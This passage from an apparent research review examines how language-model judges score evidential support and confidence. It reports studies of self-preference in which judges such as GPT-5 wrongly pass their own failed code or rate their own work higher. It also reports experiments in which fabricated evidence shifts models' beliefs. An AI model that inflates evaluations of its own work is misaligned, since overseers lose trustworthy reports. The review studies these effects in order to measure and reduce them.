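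The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. For example, they changed the reference for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. A candidate that names Bing Russell now matches the reference, and one that names Shere Khan doesn't. The table shows how often judges got these cases wrong on general-knowledge questions, with the error rates for the original references in brackets.

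| Judge | Rejected a false answer that matched the reference | Accepted a true answer that didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% (6%) | 8% (2%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46% (1%) | 26% (4%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 25% (0%) | 35% (12%) |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 2% (1%) | 16% (2%) |
| GPT-5 | 1% (0%) | 7% (3%) |

Both kinds of leakage occurred, and they varied independently. GPT-4o mostly rejected answers it believed were false, while Qwen-2.5-72B more often accepted true answers that the reference contradicted. GPT-5 almost never rejected an answer that matched the reference, but it accepted 7% of the true answers that didn't match. Support scores with these errors would stay close to the model's opinion instead of following the evidence, so they would be too high for true claims and too low for claims the model disbelieves.

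A further experiment supports this explanation. Accuracy hardly fell when the replacement reference was the judge's own wrong answer to the question. So the judges could follow the instructions as long as the reference agreed with their own answers.

Changing the prompt helped only partly. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy was 37 percentage points lower with the wrong references than with the original ones. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the gap to 23 points, and adding worked examples reduced it to 33. Asking it to reason first increased the gap to 40 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had overridden the reference with its own knowledge. With more plausible wrong references, the gap was 13 points under the standard prompt, and reasoning reduced it to 8.

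GPT-5's good results may not carry over to judging whether a passage supports a claim, which is harder than comparing an answer with a reference. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer multiple-choice questions using only a given passage. GPT-5.2 was about 31 percentage points less accurate when the passage contradicted its beliefs in an implausible way than when the passage agreed with them. One implausible passage attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party.

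The opposite problem occurred when the researchers told models to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 got 89% right when the passage agreed with it, 72% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and only 34% when the contradiction was plausible. The model seems unable to fully separate the two sources, whichever one it is told to use.

Conflict made little difference when models had to copy a sentence from the passage. Repeating the passage in the prompt made models rely on it more. A support prompt could therefore have the model quote the relevant observation before giving a score, although Sun and colleagues didn't test support scores.

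In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), two models judged which claims from a stream another model should learn. Some claims were true facts that were new, so the judges had no prior opinion about them. When these facts came with a source, phi4 accepted 99% of them and Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, accepted 65%. Neither accepted any without a source. The paper treats those rejections as a drawback because the facts were true, but a support score should be low for any claim without evidence, even a true one.

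A fixed-claim test should therefore include claims the model rates as likely true, claims it rates as likely false, and invented claims its training gives it no basis to judge. If a claim rated likely true scores 0.6 without any evidence and an invented one scores 0.1, the difference directly measures the leak. Claims about a private individual are closer to the invented kind, but a model can still draw on what is typical of most people, such as owning a suit.

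### Adding irrelevant and contradicting passages

Search systems often return the right passage along with useless or wrong ones. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects models' stated confidence in their answers. Two open 8-billion-parameter models answered questions using one passage that contained the right answer, and then with two more passages added that were irrelevant, related but unhelpful, or in favour of a wrong answer. The model can change its answer between conditions, so the claim isn't strictly fixed.

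Irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence, so extra text alone can make a score too high. This matters for research agents that receive full documents instead of search snippets, since most of a long document has no bearing on any one claim.

When two passages backing a wrong answer were added to the one backing the right answer, confidence stayed about the same, though it should have fallen. ECE rose by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other. These are apparently percentage points, because the paper calculates its main result that way.

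Liu and colleagues then trained four models to follow three rules: ignore irrelevant passages, rely on their own knowledge when passages contradict each other, and do the same when no passage helps. Each model wrote several responses to questions with noisy passages, judging each passage before answering and stating its confidence. The researchers kept about 2,000 responses that judged the passages correctly, followed the rules and stated a confidence that closely matched whether the answer was correct, then trained the model on them. The table compares this training with putting the rules in the prompt, averaged over four sets of questions.

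| Model | ECE before | ECE, rules in prompt | ECE after training | AUROC before | AUROC, rules in prompt | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.266 | 0.605 | 0.667 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.264 | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.657 | 0.615 | 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.344 | 0.654 | 0.571 | 0.723 |

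The prompt improved calibration for all four models but made three of them worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training improved both measures for every model. Training on only the answers and confidence scores, without the judgements about passages, helped much less and worsened calibration for both DeepSeek models. Even after the full training, ECE was above 0.25 for all four models, which the paper calls unsatisfactory. The models are small, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

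Two of the three rules would be wrong for a support score because they have the model fall back on its own knowledge, which encourages the leakage that a support score should avoid. The rule about irrelevant passages applies equally to support scores.

*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured uncertainty without asking the model for a score. For each multiple-choice question, the method keeps every option to which the model assigns enough probability. The threshold is set so that the kept options include the right answer about 90% of the time. The more options the method keeps, the more uncertain the model is.

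The researchers added ten random documents to the ten that the search had found. This hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B on a set of programming questions, 88% of which it could answer without any documents. On questions about a code repository and on checking facts in dialogues, most systems became less accurate and less certain.

This looks better than the rising confidence in *NOVA*, but the measure may explain the difference. If researchers recalculate the threshold for each condition, as they usually do, the method has to keep more options when accuracy falls so that the sets still include the right answer often enough. Larger sets then show that the answers got worse, but the model may not have detected the noise.

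In another condition, Nguyen and colleagues changed only the confidence values shown to the model, keeping the question, options and documents the same. They recorded the model's confidence in each option as it answered each question. Then they swapped the highest value with a lower one, showed the model the altered values, and asked again. Accuracy and certainty fell for most systems. Showing the model its real values had little effect on accuracy, except in one system that alternates between searching and reasoning.

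A model's earlier scores can influence its later judgement even when the evidence is the same. GUM's revision step shows the model the old scores along with the old observations, so a mistaken 0.9 could make the next score too high. Leaving the old scores out of the prompt would avoid this, and comparing results with and without them would measure the effect.

### Evidence that supports a claim and evidence that deserves belief

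A support score that follows the evidence perfectly will also follow fabricated evidence. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such evidence changes what models believe. They had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims. A third were obviously false, a third mixed true and false details, and a third were subtle distortions. One copy of the model drafted evidence for each claim, another checked it for conflicts with known facts, and a third rewrote it to remove them. The tested models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for the subtle distortions.

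| Model | No evidence | First draft | One rewrite | Three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

The first drafts of the fabricated evidence had little effect, and slightly lowered GPT-5's belief, so not all evidence was persuasive. A single rewrite moved every average belief score above the midpoint of the scale. Reasoning made Qwen-turbo easier to persuade, perhaps because it worked through the implications of the evidence without questioning its source. The fabricated evidence also changed the models' advice. After seeing it, GPT-5 changed 29% of its recommendations, often from cautious to potentially harmful ones.

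Wan and colleagues report that belief rose by 93% on average. Percentage increases mean little on a scale that starts at 1, but GPT-5's change from 1.94 to 3.91 covers about half the scale.

Human experts also rated, on a separate five-grade questionnaire, how clearly the fabricated evidence was meant to support the claim. The average rating was 3.68, and the experts judged that 90% of the items clearly supported the claim. The models whose beliefs were being tested did not answer this questionnaire, but GPT-5 separately classified about 99% of the evidence as directly or indirectly supporting the claims.

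A high support score for these false claims would therefore have been correct. The mistake was to believe the evidence, and the experts might have made the same mistake, since they rated the evidence 3.79 out of 5 for credibility on average. A reader who has only the text and can't check its source has some reason to believe the claims more. The study counts every such increase in belief as a failure, which is too strict for a test of reasoning but is a fair measure of how easily someone could manipulate a model.

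Support and credibility can be combined in a simple formula. Let s be the probability of the claim if the evidence is genuine, r the probability that it is genuine, and b the probability of the claim without it. If fabricated evidence has no bearing on the claim, then

P(claim) = r·s + (1 − r)·b.

Suppose an email thanks the user for joining an investment club. If the email is genuine, the claim that they joined is 95% likely. Without the email, the claim is 1% likely. If the email is 98% likely to be genuine, the claim's probability is 0.93. If it is probably phishing, with a 5% chance of being genuine, the probability is 0.06. The email's text supports the claim equally well in both cases. A fixed-claim test can separate support from probability by keeping the text the same and changing only the sender. When the new sender is less trustworthy, the probability should fall while the support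 score stays the same.

To counter the misleading evidence, Wan and colleagues had a model describe the deceptive intent behind it and placed this description before the evidence as a warning. GPT-5's average belief in the subtle distortions fell from 3.91 to 2.81 when GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, but only to 3.37 when GPT-5 wrote them and 3.51 when Qwen2.5-72B did. GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, which may have made the deception easier for it to describe. The main results cover only false claims, so they don't show whether the warnings would also make models doubt true claims supported by genuine evidence.

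Repeating the passage makes a model's answers follow it more closely, which is right for a support score, but Sun and colleagues found that it hurt performance when the model should have relied on its own knowledge. If a system has to assess both how well an email supports a claim and whether to act on it, asking about support and the source's reliability separately is safer.

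## Experiments that change who wrote the claim

Researchers can also keep the quality of a text the same and change who wrote it, or only who the judge believes wrote it. These experiments test for self-preference, which could inflate the support scores in a system like GUM.

Almost all of these experiments measure ratings of quality, such as whether code works or which medical answer is better, rather than ratings of evidential support. They are therefore better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is in support scores.

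### Why a raw gap proves little

A judge may rate its own answers higher because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models choose the better of two answers. No judge assessed its own answers, so the study measures whether judges favour answers from other models in their family. The table shows the results for two of the families, with draws counted as half a win.

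| Family | Win rate with its own judge | Other families' win rate with that judge | Raw gap | Win rate with the other judges | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 16.0 | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | −0.4 | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Compared with the other judges, Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points. The raw gap makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. After this correction, the gap ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families, and it persisted when the researchers used human verdicts to control for quality.

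Comparing judges creates a new problem when they give scores instead of choosing a winner, because some judges are more lenient than others. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models graded one another's conversations. The judges' average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.72, about as widely as the average quality of the models. To remove both differences, the study calculated

self-preference = score − author's average − judge's average + overall average,

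where the score is the one a model gives its own work. All eleven models still favoured themselves, by an average of 2.6 points out of 100.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) instead measured quality by human ratings and allowed for differences in leniency. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers too high, while Llama 3 8B rated its own too low.

A judge that answered a question wrongly may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right. If it picks at random, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time without any favouritism.

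### Wrongly passing one's own failures

Pombal, Rei and Martins, in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, so the correct verdicts were known. Twelve models responded to formatting instructions, such as "no commas", and wrote code that had to pass 5,685 tests. The same models then judged whether each output met each criterion.

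The study looks only at criteria that an output failed. It divides how often a judge wrongly passes its own failures by how often it wrongly passes those of models from other families. A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of the others' has a ratio of 6/4, or 1.5, so it is 50% more likely to miss a failure when the output is its own. Leniency alone doesn't produce a high ratio, because it raises both numbers.

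On the code tests, six of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1.5. The table shows seven judges.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Own failures wrongly passed | Others' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
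| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the same share of their own failures, but GPT-5's ratio is about twelve times as high because it almost never missed other models' failures. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy in the study, 97%, despite missing many of its own failures, because it wrote good code and failed only 337 tests. The 128 failures it wrongly passed make up about 0.2% of its nearly 70,000 verdicts. A support rater could have the same weakness and still score very well on a test that mixes claims from many models.

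On the formatting instructions, most ratios were close to 1. GPT-5's was 1.47, but this comes from 7 mistakes on 32 failures, and the margin of error runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

A strong programmer's bugs may be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one similarly capable model had failed. GPT-5's ratio was then between 5.5 and 12.3, depending on the other model. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the original ratio of 20. But the two programs contain different bugs even when they fail the same test, and the misunderstanding that made GPT-5 write a bug could also make it overlook that bug.

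The third benchmark, HealthBench, grades medical conversations on criteria, some of which are subjective. Compared with how they rated other models, Gemma 3 4B scored itself nearly 11 points too high out of 100, and GPT-5 4.6 points too high. "Too high" means higher than a majority vote of five models, so any error that most of the five share also affects these figures.

More reasoning didn't help. On the formatting instructions, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort from the default to high improved its accuracy from 84% to 92% but also raised its ratio from 0.98 to 1.63.

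### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies mistook uncertainty for self-preference. Those studies had a judge compare its own answer with another model's, and counted how often it voted for its own when its own was worse. Roytburg and colleagues added a control:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer by another model. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
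2. Find a third model whose answer to the same question is also worse than the reference.
3. Have the judge compare that answer with the same reference, and record the probability that it votes for the worse answer.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the differences over all the questions.

The judge has no answer of its own in step 3, so any votes for the worse answer are ordinary mistakes. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answer with an average probability of 62.0%, and for other models' wrong answers with a probability of 42.7%. Earlier studies would have counted the full 62.0% as self-preference, but only the difference of 19.3 percentage points depends on who wrote the answer.

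Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies this way, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no remaining bias or favoured other models, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

The average reduction of 89.6% reflects flaws in the earlier measure more than a lack of bias in the judges. A judge that guesses on every question would score 50% on the earlier measure, and the control would correctly remove all of it. The average also includes judges that preferred other models' wrong answers. Their reductions exceed 100% and offset the results of judges with a clear bias. Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, went from 18.7% to −12.6 points on general knowledge, a reduction of 167%.

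Larger models tended to have more bias left. For Qwen2.5-72B, 31% to 40% of the original figure remained on general knowledge, maths and code. Each result comes from only 20 to 50 questions, because a capable model gives few wrong answers, but all three were statistically significant.

A judge might also prefer its own wrong answer because it is a more plausible mistake. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise, so the judge's particular mistake doesn't seem to explain the remaining bias. The wording and the reasoning around the answer remain possible explanations.

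### Labels without a recognisable style

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They found that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiments with their control, the bias reversed. The probability that GPT-4 voted for a worse summary was 47% to 49% when the summary was its own, and 67% to 70% when it was another author's.

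Recognition may still matter in other tasks. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each piece of code. For code the model had written, the ratio was 1.88 when it said yes and 0.72 when it said no. However, a model might form a good opinion of the code first and be more inclined to claim it as a result.

Familiarity is a competing explanation, because a judge can more easily predict text from its own family, and models tend to prefer predictable text. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of their own family's answers as to each token of other families' answers. Including this difference in the analysis reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues treat this as a correlation, since predictability and family membership go together.

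Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections of prewritten items instead of text the models had written, so a judge couldn't recognise its own phrasing. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 story ingredients, such as events and characters. The models then rated the 300 selections for originality, coherence and two other qualities on a scale from 1 to 7.

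In the blind round, judges didn't know who had made a selection. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score, but this mostly reflected quality. Kimi K2.6, for example, rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. After controlling for quality and for how strict each judge was, Chae and colleagues estimated a self-preference of 0.18 points. This fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything one of the same two scores.

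That exclusion affects the result, but another analysis supports the same result. With all ten judges included and the size of the bias allowed to differ between them, the average self-preference wasn't significant. The judges differed considerably, however, so an average near zero doesn't mean that each judge was impartial. Some may have favoured their own selections while others marked them down.

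In the second round, Chae and colleagues paired a judge's own selections with another model's selections that the judge had rated about equally in the blind round. The judge then rated each selection twice, once labeled "your own selection" and once attributed to "another language model". The table shows the average scores.

| Who made the selection | Label "your own" | Label "another language model" |
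|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The authorship label changed the score by about 0.4 points, whether or not it was true. Actual authorship made no difference, as expected, because the researchers had chosen pairs that the judge rated equally. The label's effect is much stronger evidence, because nothing else about the selection changed. Six judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised the scores of selections labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of the rest.

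The label also affected ratings of research proposals. Proposals labelled as the judge's own scored higher for novelty and excitement but slightly lower for feasibility. Feasibility is arguably closer to support than excitement is, because it depends on whether a plan would work rather than on how appealing it is. So telling a model that a claim is its own might not raise the support score.

### How the results fit together

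The experiments don't control for the same things, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

| Experiment | Comparison | What could explain a difference besides favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| Pombal and colleagues, all code tests | Own failures and other models' failures | Own failures are harder to spot |
| Pombal and colleagues, shared failures | Own and another model's failures on the same test | The judge repeats its own misunderstanding |
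| Roytburg and colleagues | Own and another model's worse answer to the same question | The judge finds its own style or reasoning more convincing |
| Chae and colleagues, blind | Own and other models' selections, adjusted for quality | The judge's tastes |
| Chae and colleagues, labels | The same selection with two labels | Nothing except the label |

The ratio that Pombal and colleagues report can be converted to the kind of percentage that Roytburg and colleagues report. If a judge's ratio is R, its ordinary error rate on other models' work accounts for 1/R of the mistakes it makes when judging its own work. On the formatting instructions, the median ratio was 1.07, so ordinary errors account for about 93% of those mistakes, close to the 89.6% that Roytburg and colleagues found. For GPT-5 on code, ordinary errors account for only 5%, or 8% to 18% on the shared failures.

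Both studies found that most of what looks like self-preference in a typical judge is ordinary error, but their results differ for the strongest judges on code. Roytburg and colleagues found at most about 10 points of bias on programming tasks, while GPT-5 missed its own failures 36 points more often than it missed other models' failures. But Roytburg and colleagues tested older and mostly smaller models, and their results also suggest that the bias grows with capability, so GPT-5 may be an extreme case of the same trend.

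A newer study is harder to reconcile with the blind round of the label experiment. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it, and all eight favoured their own.

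Comparing rankings of the same answer controls for differences in quality and leniency, but not for differences in medical opinion. A model that rates a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it, then rank that answer highly for the same reason, even when the author's name is hidden. Choosing story ingredients involves no such opinions, which may be why the blind bias disappeared there and not here.

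Ansari and colleagues also found that naming the model behind each answer slightly weakened the bias, by 0.09 places, whereas labels strengthened it in the story experiment. But there, Chae and colleagues told the judge directly that the work was its own. A model given only names may not recognize its own, and the other names may also affect its judgments.

After these controls, a model still rates work differently when told the work is its own, and some judges, especially strong ones, favour their own work even when not told which work is theirs. The size of this second effect varies too much between models and tasks for a single correction to work.

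### Self-preference when rating support

One study comes close to testing self-preference in support ratings. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a request, and had three judge models decide whether everything in the answer was grounded in the document. The judges also wrote some of the answers. Jacovi and colleagues report that models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than other models' answers.

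That gap is raw, but the published scores allow a better estimate. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge rated as grounded, averaged over the public and private halves of the benchmark.

| Answers by | Judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judged by GPT-4o | Judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 73.8 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
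| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4 | 73.3 | 85.0 | 82.2 |
| Average | 88.6 | 73.9 | 82.3 | 81.6 |

Applying the formula from *Composition, Not Conversation* to GPT-4o gives 73.8 − 79.8 − 73.9 + 81.6, or 1.7 points. The result is 0.3 for Gemini and 2.1 for Claude, and the average across all three models is about 1.3. With only three models, each judge's rating of itself makes up a third of the averages, so the formula understates any real effect by a third. Correcting for that gives a self-preference of about 2 points. The estimate is rough. It comes from three old models, and the individual scores have margins of error of up to about 2 points.

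The choice of judge mattered far more. Gemini labeled 88.6% of these answers as grounded, and GPT-4o labeled 73.9% as grounded. In a separate test against human labels, Gemini labeled 56% of the ungrounded answers as grounded, and GPT-4o did so for 32%.

Other evidence on support is thinner and mixed. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), two outside judges found the fewest unsupported answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini itself found 31 unsupported answers of its own and 29 from o3-mini-high. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 ranked itself first among seven models for a university policy assistant that answers from retrieved documents. The researchers added two outside judges but could neither confirm nor rule out self-preference.

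*LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports that models showed little preference for passages they had written when choosing which to rely on, and that factual accuracy mattered more. This is reassuring for systems that store model-written text and retrieve it later. But the result concerns who wrote the evidence, so it doesn't show whether models give higher support scores to claims they wrote.

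The most careful test of citation judges is *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), in which eight models judged whether cited sources supported 624 claims, many of which contained deliberate errors. The judges were about equally good overall, but some tended to accept bad citations and others to reject good ones. All the claims came from a single prepared report, so the results don't show whether a judge is more lenient towards its own claims.

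A direct test would combine these designs, which none of the studies above does. Several models would draw claims from the same emails, people would label which claims the emails support, and every model would score every claim. Researchers could then compare each model's scores for its own unsupported claims with its scores for other models' unsupported claims from the same emails.

### Panels of judges

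A panel has several models rate the same output and takes the average or the majority verdict. When Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges from different families, the ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's code and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's code. On the formatting instructions, the reductions were small and not statistically significant.

Outvoting a biased judge works only if the other judges don't make the same mistakes. The five judges tended to share mistakes, since they agreed slightly more often than chance even on code tests that every model had failed, where any passing verdict was wrong.

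Pombal and colleagues attribute the benefit of panels mainly to including accurate judges. The regression they cite relates a panel's make-up to the average of its members' individual ratios before any vote, so it can't measure what voting adds or show that accurate judges explain the benefit. In fact, panels of more accurate judges had higher average ratios, which fits GPT-5's result.

The choice of judges for a panel also affects the results. Awuni and colleagues compared panels of different composition with one that represented all four model families equally, and 18.5% of the outcomes changed. If two judges come from the same family, that family's answers get two votes from judges inclined to favor them.

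For citations, *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a panel can't replace labels known to be correct, because averaging judges with different standards doesn't show which standard is right. Disagreement within a panel still helps identify claims that a person should check. When Leung and colleagues had six models label citations, the models disagreed on 115 of the 624 judgements about factual support. On those 115, individual models matched the final human decision only 43% to 67% of the time.

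### Choosing a rater for support scores

The easiest precaution is to hide who wrote the claim. A prompt that asks how well the emails support "your claim" includes the kind of label that changed scores in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, but it can say "the following claim" instead. GUM's prompt reveals authorship even without a label, because the model writes the score directly after its own reasoning and claim.

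Rating a claim in a fresh call, without the original reasoning, removes that cue but isn't enough to prevent bias. The judges in these experiments rated finished outputs in separate prompts, and many still favoured their own. The experiments also don't measure how much worse the bias is when a model argues for a claim and rates it in the same response, as GUM does.

A judge from another model family is a better option than a different model from the same family. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass failed code from its relative GPT-oss-120B as from unrelated models. An outside judge must also be good at the task. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 58% of the failed code from unrelated models, a higher rate than GPT-5's 38% on its own failed code. Before replacing a self-rating, developers should therefore test both raters on unsupported claims from the model whose claims they will rate,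 and count how many each accepts.

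## Measurements inside the model

The experiments described so far use what a model writes. Researchers who can see inside a model can also investigate whether a written score reflects something the network has computed about its claim or is only text that sounds confident. If it is only text, a support score of 0.9 is little more informative than the word "clearly".

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue for the second possibility. When someone asks a language model how confident it is, the reply is more generated text. They argue that a model learns from human writing how people talk when they are sure of something, but not how often those people turn out to be right. A larger model trained on the same kind of text would have the same problem, so calibration has to come from outside, for example by rescaling the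 scores against known outcomes. All three are affiliated with a company that builds an alternative to language models for quantitative decisions.

Everything a language model writes is generated text, so the fact that a score is generated text doesn't settle whether it can be trusted. When a model writes "Paris" as the capital of France, the word still depends on what the network has stored about France. Training with a Brier reward also teaches a model how often it is right. The answer depends on which computation produces the score.

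### Where the number comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, computes the confidence it states. They showed the model trivia questions with the answers it had given earlier. It graded each answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning first. The grades were fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.12, and had an AUROC of 0.71.

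At every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which can depend only on the text up to that point. In this prompt, a line break separates the answer from the request for a grade that follows. If the activations at the line break contain information about confidence, the model must therefore have computed it before processing the request.

Kumaran and colleagues first tested whether those activations affect the grade, using a method called steering. They averaged the line break's activations separately over 25 answers with the highest grade and 25 with the lowest, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the activations on other questions raised the grade, and subtracting it lowered the grade.

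Next, they tested how much of the necessary information the line break holds. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which made the model choose the lowest grade. Restoring the original activations (called patching) at the line break alone, in a single layer, recovered 24% of the lost confidence.

The researchers swapped activations between questions to test whether the activations at the line break hold only the content of the answer, from which the model works out a grade later. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the grade of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the grade of the low-confidence one. Swaps between questions with similar grades had much less effect. The activations therefore carry information about confidence that applies across questions.

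None of these changes had a comparable effect one token later. The effects at the line break also peaked in earlier layers than those at the last token before the grade. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model assesses its answer automatically, stores the result and retrieves it when asked.

The evidence that the model stores something is stronger than the evidence that it computes nothing new on request. Blocking the last token from reading the question and answer hardly changed the grades, but the more than one hundred tokens of instructions between the answer and the last token could have read the answer instead. Blocking every later token from reading the answer changed 70% of the grades. Letting only the line break read it reduced this to 40%. The line break is therefore an important route, but the model may do some of the assessment after the request.

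Six summary measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in the grades, and the line break's activations explained another 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, rather than just reporting how probable its tokens were. Some of the 38% could have other causes, since activations also reflect the topic and the wording, and a model may grade some topics higher whether or not it knows them well. Even with the additional information, the grades were no better than the average token probability at separating right from wrong answers (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

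The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and, with one exception, for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Replacing the line break's activations with an average made no difference in Magistral, apparently because the reasoning before the answer held the same information. Confidence became easier to read from the reasoning towards its end. In a system like GUM, which writes its reasoning before the claim, much of the score may also be determined before the claim is complete.

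### Confidence in wrong answers

A model's internal assessment can still be poor. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of high confidence in wrong answers in two 3-billion-parameter models. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one, selected the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence, and traced which parts of the network were responsible. They found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that was largely the same across question sets.

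They then tried other replacements in Qwen2.5-3B. In one example, the model had wrongly answered that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an "architect". The table shows how much each replacement reduced the model's preference for high over low confidence numbers, measured on the network's raw output scores.

| Replacement | Example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
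| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible but wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

The model's confidence fell by about the same amount whether the new answer was true, plausible or absurd. Zhao and colleagues conclude that its confidence in an answer depends on whether it gave that answer, rather than on whether the answer is true.

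The result could also reflect a genuine internal assessment. A model that wrongly represents Feilden as an architect should be less confident in every other answer, including the correct one. But it should be much less confident in "board game" than in "priest", and the difference was small. The cases were also selected, so the result describes one type of error, not how these models rate all their answers. In other cases, the correct answer raised the model's confidence, and a different set of components was responsible.

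Steering the ten most important components reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.570 to 0.020 on one set of questions, so these components strongly affect the level of the scores. The reduction doesn't show that the scores became better at separating right from wrong answers, because a standard method that rescales the written numbers without changing their order achieved an ECE of 0.008.

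In some small models, the stated confidence contains almost no information about whether an answer is right, even though the activations contain some. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B gave close to the maximum confidence for 97.7% of its trivia answers, and the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely above chance. Cacioli then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict from the activations whether an answer is right. Their AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and token. Cacioli also cites earlier probe results between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance.

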